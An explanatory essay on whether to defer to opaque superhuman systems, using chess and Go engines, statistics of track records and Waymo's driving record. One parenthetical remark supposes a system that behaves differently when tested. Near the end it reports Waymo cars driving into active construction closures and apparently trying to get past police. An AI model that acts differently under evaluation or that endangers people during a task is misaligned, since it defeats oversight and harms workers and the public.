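# Deferring to opaque superhuman performance on the strength of a track record

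## Superhuman systems no one can follow, and the argument for deferring to them

Some computer systems now do particular tasks better than any person, in ways no person can follow. Chess engines, which professional players use to analyse positions, are a familiar example. Suppose a grandmaster is preparing for a tournament, and an engine recommends giving up a rook for a bishop without gaining an attack or any pawns in return. The engine also displays a number estimating how the game will go and a sequence of good moves for both sides. The grandmaster plays through the sequence and still cannot see what the sacrifice achieves. The engine cannot give a reason, only more numbers and sequences. Yet the grandmaster would have almost no chance of beating it in a game.

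When a chess engine plays a move that a grandmaster can't understand, the move could be a blunder or a good move that is beyond the grandmaster. The engine's history of winning favours the second explanation. A doctor faces much the same choice when software with excellent results flags a scan that looks healthy, and so will anyone who takes advice from a system that outperforms them but can't explain its reasons.

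A system is *opaque* if people can see its outputs but cannot follow or reconstruct the reasons for them. This can be true even when its code is public. Anyone can download the code of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, but that won't make its rook sacrifice any less puzzling.

*Superhuman performance* means doing a defined task reliably better than the best humans. Chess engines easily meet this standard. According to Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines*, as of 2023 the world's strongest player, Magnus Carlsen, would have had no practical chance of beating Stockfish running on a phone. The label applies only to the defined task. Stockfish is superhuman at finding strong moves, but nobody has shown that it is any good at choosing the opening most likely to unsettle a particular opponent.

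A system's *track record* consists only of its past outputs that somebody checked and the results of those checks. A *checkable question* is one whose answer people can confirm independently of the system, by proof, by measurement or by an outcome that arrives in time. For example, people can confirm who won a chess game within hours of its start. An *uncheckable question* is one whose answer people can't confirm by the time someone has to decide, or can never confirm. For example, a patient who has an operation never learns how the same illness would have progressed without it.

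*Deference* means adopting a system's verdict because the system gave it, without seeing the reasons for it. A grandmaster who studies a chess engine's sacrifice for a week, comes to understand it and then plays it is not deferring. People defer to machines constantly and mostly without harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people respond to AI systems that display their reasoning, treats the calculator as a legitimate authority because its users understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. A grandmaster who plays the sacrifice without understanding it is in a stranger position, knowing exactly what the engine is for but nothing about why it chose the move. If trusting the engine is justified in this case, most of the justification has to come from its track record.

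### How an engine arrives at a move

AlphaZero, which the Google laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. At its centre is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters θ. The function takes a board position s and returns two things:

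(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, used to choose which moves to examine. The number v is an estimate of the expected result from that position, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Engineers call the part that produces p the policy and the part that produces v the value. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a separate network for each.

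A search then compares continuations by simulating many lines of play from the current position. At each step it chooses a move that combines a high probability from the policy, good values in earlier simulations and few previous visits. Favouring rarely visited moves keeps the search from settling on one move too early. When a line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, which is included in the averages of the moves that led there. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the policy controls how broad the tree of continuations gets and the value controls how deep it has to go, since the search need not play each line out to the end. The engine then plays the move tried in the most simulations, or picks one at random in proportion to those counts.

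To illustrate the rook sacrifice with invented numbers, suppose the policy gives an ordinary retreat of the rook 60% and the sacrifice 2%. Nearly all the early simulations go to the retreat, but a few go to the sacrifice because it has hardly any visits. The positions they reach average +0.3, against +0.1 after the retreat. More simulations follow, the average holds up, and by the end the sacrifice has the most visits. The engine gives up the rook because a very large number of later positions received slightly higher values, on average, than the positions after the retreat. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, or nearly five million in a minute-long move.

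Volume is only part of the difficulty. The 2016 version of Stockfish searched far more, about 70 million positions per second, and yet a person could read its assessment of any single one. It added up features that people had written by hand, such as material, mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. AlphaZero's v comes with no such breakdown, and the way DeepMind trained it explains why. The program played against itself, and after each batch of games the training procedure adjusted θ to reduce this quantity:

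l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the estimate v is far from the game's actual result z. The second is large when the policy's proposals p differ from π, the distribution of moves the search produced. The third keeps the parameters small. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a person could put the resulting judgment into words, so training keeps internal quantities that help predict the winner, whether or not chess players have a name for them.

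The method worked very well. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero is only partly opaque. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network contains human chess concepts. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained simple linear models (probes) to predict concepts such as mobility or a passed pawn from the network's internal activity. Many of the predictions were good, and often better than predictions from the raw board, which indicates that the network computes something close to what players mean by those words. But the match was incomplete, and probes detect only correlation. They can show that the network contains information about king safety, but not that king safety decided a particular move. So the grandmaster may learn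 a lot about what the network represents and still not know why it gave up the rook. Garry Kasparov, another former world champion and an admirer of AlphaZero, wrote in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that "Explainability is still an issue".

### The argument in four premises

A grandmaster who plays the sacrifice on trust relies on an argument that people rarely write out in full. It has four premises, and the fourth is a rule about what to do when the other three are true.

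1. The record shows that the system is better than we are in some domain.
2. The question at hand is one for which that record is evidence.
3. When a superior performer's output baffles us, insight is likelier than error.
4. We should therefore put its verdict in place of our own.

Superiority, in premise 1, is relative to a person and a subject. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange borrows a definition that makes this explicit. An epistemic authority is someone in a substantially better position than you in a given domain, whom you rightly recognise as such, and who can help you reach your goals there, such as forming true beliefs. Some philosophers also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons, which would rule out a chess engine. Lange thinks this requirement should be dropped because some AI systems already plainly fill the role.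 He expects few current systems to meet the full standard of sustained accuracy, continuing checks and ways for users to notice failure, though chess engines come closer than most. Superhuman ability also makes it harder to get a second opinion. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask a better one, but a grandmaster who doubts an engine has no stronger human to ask, only another engine.

Premise 2 requires almost no extrapolation in chess, where the record consists of chess games and the question is about a chess position. A small gap remains because the record covers whole games and the question concerns one move, and a program can win a game despite a weak move. Outside chess the gap can be very wide, because people often want advice most on questions they cannot check, and a track record, by definition, contains none of those.

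A commentary on AlphaGo from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, clearly states the idea that bafflement points to insight. If you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that X was worse than you thought or that Y was better. The commentary compares this to share prices, which sometimes make big moves whose net direction you personally cannot predict. AlphaGo likewise falls short of perfect play, but human professionals cannot detect where. The usual example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. DeepMind's co-founder recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*).

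Some arithmetic shows why premise 3 is persuasive. Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no questions a system is right 95% of the time and a human expert 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The system is right and the expert wrong on 28.5% of the questions, and the reverse happens on 3.5%. They therefore disagree on 32% of the questions, and the system is right in about 89% of those disagreements. An expert who knows only that the two answers differ should favor the system's answer.

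However, that 89% is an average over all disagreements, not just those where the system's output is baffling. An output may be baffling because it is deep or because the system handles that kind of case badly. Kasparov warns that even in chess, a program will sometimes fail to detect exceptions to its rules. If failures are more common among baffling outputs than among disagreements in general, the figure for baffling outputs is lower than 89%, possibly a lot lower.

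Under Premise 4, the expert should set their own reasons aside, rather than just give weight to the system's verdict. Philosophers call this preemption. Lange traces the case for it, known as the track-record argument, to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. They argue that if an authority reliably outperforms you, anything short of full deference risks making you less accurate. In the example above, an expert who always adopts the system's verdict is right 95% of the time. One who sides with their own judgment in a random half of the disagreements is right 82.5% of the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed the most sweeping version of the idea. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* states it, his principle is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

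The weak point is the phrase "chosen at random". An expert who could identify even some of the 3.5% of questions on which the system is wrong and they are right, without overruling it too often elsewhere, would be right more than 95% of the time. Whether people can do this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal between domains. Lange himself rejects preemption in favour of a total evidence view, on which people weigh the system's verdict alongside their own reasons instead of letting it replace them. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, make a related argument against plain deference, even to a superintelligence. They argue that people should heed its output whenever possible while exercising their own reason as much as they can.

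### The novice and the grandmaster

Philosophers of religion have long used chess to argue that unseen reasons may exist. Skeptical theists hold that people are badly placed to judge whether God has a reason for permitting a given evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* compares this to a novice watching a grandmaster. The novice knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, but some of the moves may seem to contribute nothing to winning. William Alston used Kasparov as his example in 1996. William Rowe replied that Kasparov has a good reason to keep his plans to himself during a match, whereas a loving God would have a strong reason to explain (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*).

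The analogy relies on a sensible rule: failing to see a reason for something is evidence that there is none only if you would probably see the reason if it existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example that failing to see an elephant in your office is good evidence that there isn't one there. A novice's failure to see the point of a master's move is poor evidence that the move has no point. The rule stops the novice from concluding on that basis that the move is bad, but it gives no reason to think the move is good, and it applies equally to a stranger's odd move in the park.

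The grandmaster differs from the stranger in having a public record of years of games against strong opponents, with results that anyone can look up. Most things to which people apply the analogy have no such record. Chess engines do, so the grandmaster at the start can reasonably think that the rook sacrifice is probably sound, whereas a skeptical theist needs only the weaker claim that a hidden reason cannot be ruled out.

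## How strange moves in Go and chess were shown to be sound

People can sometimes find out afterwards whether a strange move was sound. An *anomaly* is an output that looks wrong or pointless to competent human judges. A *vindication* is later evidence, from a source other than the system, that the anomaly was sound. The best-known vindications come from Go and chess. They are a large part of why premise 3 feels obvious, but some establish much more than others.

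A program's own analysis is not independent evidence that its move was sound. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse describes a game that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, played against itself. Morse noticed a clever tactic some 50 moves ahead and concluded that the program had failed to anticipate it. The person who had run the game checked the program's output and found the tactic already in its analysis. KataGo had chosen that line as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point. This shows that KataGo had anticipated the tactic, but it doesn't show that the choice was sound, because the only evidence that the line was best is KataGo's own evaluation.

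Independent evidence that a move is sound can be a good outcome, the verdict of a stronger judge, or a proof. A good outcome is the weakest evidence about a single move, because it depends on the whole game. In an invented example, a strong program wins 95% of the time after a sound move and 90% after a slight mistake, which its opponents rarely manage to punish. Someone who was 50% confident that a move was sound should be about 51% confident after learning that the program won.

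A stronger judge, usually a later program, can analyze the position and compare the strange move with the alternatives. This gives evidence about the move as well as the player, but the evidence is only as reliable as the judge. A proof covers every possible reply, so it settles the question regardless of who is playing, but proofs are available for very few positions.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played its second game against Lee Sedol in Seoul on 10 March 2016. It played black, and its move 37 was a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line.

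Go players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and count the lines inward from the edge. Stones on the third line tend to secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth tend to project influence towards the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Professionals normally played it against a stone on the third line, so that the opponent got only a shallow strip of territory. AlphaGo played its shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone of Lee's on the fourth. This offered Lee a deeper strip, which was too much to give away under conventional theory.

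Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought the move had been relayed incorrectly. According to Quartz's *It's not a human move*, some observers thought it must be a glitch. Another professional, An Younggil, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and thought Lee's answer exquisite. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer, according to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). He resigned after 211 moves. He said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him it was creative.

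The figure that made the move famous came from DeepMind. Its parent company, Google, said the move "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human." The estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which DeepMind had first trained to predict human moves, using about 30 million of them from games between strong players, mostly amateurs, on an internet Go server. So the figure estimates how often a player like that would choose this move in this position. It doesn't measure how good the move was, since a terrible move would also get a tiny number. Google gave the same estimate for the move that set up Lee's only win, move 78 of the fourth game.

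Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* shortens this to a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which is misleading because AlphaGo itself was much more likely than that to play the move. Its search, like AlphaZero's, favoured the move with the highest sum of Q, the average result of its N earlier tries, and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move. With P at 0.0001, the bonus is almost nothing, so Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high Q. In AlphaGo, Q came partly from the value network and partly from fast simulated games played out to the end. The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore implies that AlphaGo strongly favoured the move by its own evaluation, which is again just the system's own judgement.

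Sources disagree about whether the move won the game. Hassabis calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of the game, says the shoulder hit made two odd earlier stones, moves 15 and 29, work together, and that AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory in that area. The essay *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* disputes that the move was decisive. It cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and it gives more weight to the last quarter of the game, when Lee had to play each move within a minute and seemed to stumble.

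In 2016, nobody could settle whether AlphaGo's strange moves were sound. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported that AlphaGo gave itself a high chance of winning from the midway point, while the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Lee said he had never felt he was leading. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* pointed out that AlphaGo was the only authority anyone could use to check the human commentators.

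People had the outcome, which was better evidence of the player's strength than of the move's soundness. Five games are few even for judging the player, since someone exactly as good as Lee would win at least four of them about 19% of the time. An upgraded AlphaGo then won 60 online games in a row against professionals, which an equal player would manage less than once in a quintillion attempts. That confirmed the program's strength beyond reasonable doubt, but it was still possible that AlphaGo had beaten Lee despite move 37.

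### What stronger programs made of it

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo and found that KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves. Because KataGo is a separate program, this result is good evidence that AlphaGo's move was sound.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, later assessed the move more fully in an online discussion. Before any search, a recent KataGo network's policy gives the move a probability of about 25%. The evaluation of the position hardly changes over that move or the next few. Lee's reply was also fine, and both players had other options about equally good. Wu agrees that the move surprised professionals, but says that later surprises from Go programs have had a much bigger effect on how professionals play.

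AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000 was a prediction of what people would play, while KataGo's 25% is closer to a prediction of what its own search will choose, so the 2,500-fold difference doesn't measure a rise in confidence in the move. The 25% does show that a modern network identifies the move as a candidate without any search. Wu, a strong amateur player, thinks this fits the position, because there were no critical tactics to calculate and the shapes that could result were easy to foresee. The hard part was judging whether those shapes would be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and that kind of judgment is where Go programs most exceed people.

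KataGo may not be reliable on a question this fine. In the interview with Lantz, Morse is fairly confident that a perfect player would beat it by no more than one stone, or about 14 points, and suspects the gap is closer to seven. KataGo plays more than a hundred moves in a typical game, so on Morse's estimate it loses roughly a tenth of a point per move on average. If two moves differ by less than that, KataGo's preference between them doesn't mean much, and "about equally good" is probably as precise as its analysis can be. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, sometimes marks a KataGo recommendation as a mistake when reviewing his own games. KataGo Books cautions that even on a seven-by-seven board, its analysis with KataGo cannot rigorously establish the best result and the program may still be missing something. KataGo also learned by methods derived from AlphaGo's, so the two could share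 a blind spot, and researchers have found at least one serious blind spot in KataGo.

With that allowance made, move 37 was one of several good moves, and it didn't decide the game. The professionals who first took it for a mistake were wrong, which supports premise 3, but less strongly than the legend suggests. An observer who deferred to AlphaGo at move 37 would have done about as well as one who insisted on a good conventional move.

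### Proof by working backwards

When only a few chess pieces remain, a move can be checked against a *tablebase* without relying on a judge. A tablebase lists every position that can arise with a given small set of pieces, along with its correct result. A computer builds it backwards from the end of the game. It first marks every checkmate as a loss for the side to move. Next it marks as a win every position from which a player can move to a position marked as a loss. Then it marks as a loss every position in which all legal moves give the opponent a position marked as a win. It repeats the last two steps until a pass adds nothing new. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win. When a capture or promotion changes the set of pieces, the program looks up the result in a table it built earlier.

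Written out, with D(s) as the number of single moves until checkmate from position s:

- D(s) = 0 if the side to move is in checkmate.
- D(s) = 1 + the smallest D(s′) among the lost positions s′ that the player can give the opponent, if there are any.
- D(s) = 1 + the largest D(s′) over all legal moves, if every one of them gives the opponent a won position.

When few enough pieces remain, a chess tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the answer, without relying on estimates. The winning side takes the shortest route to victory, while the losing side delays it as long as possible. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with ordinary engines, which produce strong moves for any position but usually can't guarantee their quality.

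The drawback is the storage the tables need, which by 2016 was more than a hundred terabytes for seven pieces. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that the tables are complete for positions with up to seven of the 32 pieces that start a game, and that work on eight was under way in 2024.

Some of the results are very strange. In one position with a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights, the stronger side can force checkmate, but it takes 262 moves. For most of that time the pieces seem to wander. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. Nobody can say what the 100th move is for, and yet there is no doubt that it is correct. (It is correct for chess without the rule that lets a player claim a draw after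 50 moves with no capture or pawn move. In a tournament the defender would escape, so even a proof holds only for the exact rules that went into it.)

Proof can also show that a superhuman system has made a mistake. Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, against the tablebases. Their version had an Elo rating of 3062, well above any human's. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested all the non-trivial endings with three and four pieces, and a random 1% of the more than 200 million positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen.

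With four pieces on the board, the strong network made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than a weaker network from early in training. Adding a search removed most of its remaining errors, and even a small search eliminated every error in positions with a depth to checkmate below 35. In one deeper position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The policy and a small search both chose the drawing move, and the program needed 12,000 simulations before it switched to a winning move.

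A forced checkmate is another kind of proof, and a person can follow it. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, a composed puzzle with a forced mate, which it hadn't found after searching 60 million positions. The winning line starts with a check and later gives up material while already behind, so the search finds no benefit until it reaches the end of the mating sequence. The engine's policy had rated a different first move about twice as likely to be best as the winning check, and 92.5% of the search went to that other move.

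Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up during a game instead of emptying. But mathematicians can construct endgames that split into independent regions, and an exact solver can work out each region and combine the results. Haque and colleagues took 120 of these positions in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver, playing White, beat KataGo in all 120. When KataGo played White, it won 109 and lost 11, a success rate that Asmaul Husna's thesis, *Analyzing KataGo*, gives as 90.8%.

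KataGo was searching only 100 positions per move in those matches, a tiny fraction of what it normally uses. But more search often didn't help. On one problem with a single winning move, it searched 200,000 positions and kept switching between three losing moves. It put White's chances of winning at 30% to 34%, when they were actually 100%. These problems are decided by half a point and come from a collection meant to be difficult, so the failure rate of 11 in 120 can't be applied to ordinary games. The failures do show that a program far stronger than any human can be wrong about a position that has been solved mathematically, and can stay wrong when given more time.

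### Sacrifices that grandmasters could learn

In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero repeatedly gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, without winning them back soon. In return, its own pieces could move more freely and Stockfish's had lasting problems. According to *Impartial Games* (2022), such evaluations and surprising moves had a profound effect on the chess community.

The first evidence that these sacrifices were sound was that AlphaZero won, and winning is stronger evidence here than it was for move 37. After a slightly wrong shoulder hit, the game goes on much as before, but an unsound sacrifice leaves the opponent with an extra piece, and a strong engine will usually win with it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AlphaZero would win 60% of the games in which its sacrifice was sound and 10% of those in which it wasn't. Then a win should raise an undecided observer's confidence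 that the sacrifice was sound from 50% to about 86%. This reasoning assumes that the opponent can punish a bad sacrifice. Stockfish at the time still relied on hand-written features, so it may have misjudged some of these positions, and a sacrifice that beat it might have failed against better defence.

AlphaZero also defeated Stockfish when Silver and colleagues started games from each of the openings that people play most, so its results didn't depend on a few openings. Later, Leela Chess Zero matched AlphaZero's performance against the same version of Stockfish on comparable hardware. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't show whether any particular sacrifice was sound, which anyone can now check by giving the position to a current engine.

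In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether people could learn what AlphaZero had learned. They searched the network's internal activity for concepts, each represented as a direction in the space of possible activity patterns. Most candidates were of no use, so the team kept only those that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another network that lacked it could learn it from examples, and new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. For each remaining concept, they collected positions in which it guided AlphaZero's choice of move.

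Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those positions, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. More importantly, the tests counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so a grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's recurring mistakes would also have scored better. The study is good evidence that the concepts were real patterns that carry over to new positions and that an expert can grasp, but evidence that they are good chess has to come from game results, stronger engines or proof.

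Something similar had already happened in Go, under less controlled conditions. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes how AlphaGo invaded corners early in the game, at the point three lines in from both edges. Textbooks disparaged this because the usual sequence gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so it kept the territory and conceded much less influence. Within months, at least one professional had tried this in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, won a tournament game with another AlphaGo variation, which most players would have rejected because it gave the opponent a powerful wall of stones.

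When professionals adopt an idea and win with it, they are testing it, because they play the rest of the game without the machine's help. Adoption alone is weaker evidence, since players may simply be deferring to the program. In the discussion where Wu assessed move 37, a longtime amateur wrote that some older opening variations had vanished from amateur games because players had been told they were bad, though the players couldn't see why. Even millions of such games would add no evidence beyond the program's original evaluation. The grandmasters in the PNAS study understood an idea well enough to use it in new positions, so they could also test it in positions where they would expect it to fail.

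## What a record of success measures and what it misses

AlphaGo's 60 straight online wins left no reasonable doubt that it was stronger than the professionals it played, but they did not show that it would never lose to one. A run of successes can support Premise 1, that the record shows the system is better than we are, by putting an upper limit on how often the system fails. A longer run lowers that limit, but whether the limit applies to the next case depends on things the run cannot confirm.

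### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, which statisticians call the rule of three, is that after n cases without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a run of n cases without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. After 60 wins, AlphaGo's chance of losing another such game was below about 5%. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%. A single failure during the run raises the bound from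 3/n to about 4.7/n.

A perfect record is less reassuring about the long run than it sounds. Someone who starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely, and then sees n successes in a row, should put the chance of another n successes at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A thousand successes are therefore very good evidence that the next case will succeed, but they leave only about an even chance that the next thousand all will.

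The derivation also assumes that the cases are independent, that later cases resemble earlier ones, that the system stays the same and that somebody notices every failure.

Cases that come in clusters are not independent. If a system tends to get a whole topic right or wrong, a thousand questions on 50 topics may amount to only 50 independent cases. A clean record then shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%, rather than the 0.3% that a thousand independent cases would support.

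Later cases can differ from earlier ones in ways that the total hides. If only ten of those thousand cases were of some unusual kind, the record puts the failure rate for that kind below 26%, which is hardly a guarantee. A recent example comes from Go. In the interview with Lantz, Morse estimates that FineArt, another superhuman program, wins about 90% of casual online games in which a professional receives a two-stone handicap, a head start worth roughly one extra move. In 2026 Shin Jinseo played KataGo at the same handicap for serious prize money, lost the first game and won the next two. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. But KataGo is a different program, the organisers had left its special handicap settings off, and Shin was playing a match, not a casual game at a minute a move. The casual record was a poor guide to the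 match. (A system that behaves differently when somebody is testing it would make the record a poor guide to everything else.)

Developers also keep changing their systems, and strictly speaking, each update starts the count again. The old record is still some evidence about a new version that closely resembles the old one, but how much depends on what the developers changed, which we can't learn by counting successes.

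If a system has no recorded failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, provided people notice every failure. If they notice only a fifth of failures, the bound rises to about 15/n. Failures are much easier to overlook in medicine than in chess, where nobody misses a loss. For example, a patient treated for a disease they never had may appear to have been cured.

### How far a car must drive

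Driving is a good test of what a record can show, because the outcomes are public and the most serious failures are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to cover to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

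At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. That record was little evidence of how rarely they would cause one. By the rule of three, it put their fatality rate only somewhere below about 230 per 100 million miles, and that limit is more than 200 times the human rate.

A perfect run requires the fewest miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% requires a count of about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of x is about 1.96 × √x, and 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than people would require more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Measuring safety takes longer when the cars are safer. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, so their rates can be measured over fewer miles. Kalra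 and Paddock estimate that showing the cars match the human rate would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

Testing becomes impractical for systems that must almost never fail. If a regulator wants fewer than one failure in a billion hours of operation, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand of them, with no updates during that time. The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish very high reliability. Anyone who claims it needs other grounds, such as knowledge of how the system works, which is missing for an opaque system.

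Those other grounds for confidence matter even at modest levels of reliability. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list from a researcher who reworked the RAND calculation with colleagues, argues that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence that people could justify before it. As an invented example, suppose a system is either sound, and never fails, or has a flaw that makes it fail once in 1,000 cases on average. It then completes 1,000 cases without failing, which a flawed system would manage 37% of the time. An engineer who had good reason to be 90% confident beforehand that the system was sound should now be 96% confident. On the same record, someone who was 50% confident should now be 73% confident, and someone who was 10% confident should be only 23% confident.

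### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, now has a record that seemed out of reach in 2016. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of about 1,020). For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

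An independent study supports the figures for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police.

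Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths. Its total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their figure assumed no deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. With an expected number that small, even a large improvement is hard to tell from luck. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths and says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test. It points instead to simulations. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces the road.

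Waymo's comparison is also with average drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, whereas superhuman performance, as defined earlier, means beating the best. Waymo has modelled a sober driver who is always watching the road, but it has no real crash rate for such people, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers. That is a harder comparison, but still not one with the best drivers. The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis should replace ordinary traffic, but a careful driver deciding whether to get into one needs the missing crash rate for careful drivers.

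The 82% is an average over very different situations. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The cities in the comparison get almost no snow, so the record includes almost no driving in snow. The cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations, so the record reflects the software and its human helpers together.

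### Cars in closed lanes

The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful analysis. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who wrote that the car went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo stopped driving on freeways. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over a fault that could make them enter a closed construction zone and keep going. Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways at the end of July.

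On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into places where people were working, despite the corrective measures that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It has also paused freeway driving in the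 rest of the country.

The state's decision is compatible with the 82% because the crash figures don't cover freeways, and these incidents would not have counted as failures anyway, since they caused no collision. The cars run the same software, so three of them in one closure look more like one repeated fault than three unrelated failures. The problem came back even after the July update changed the system.

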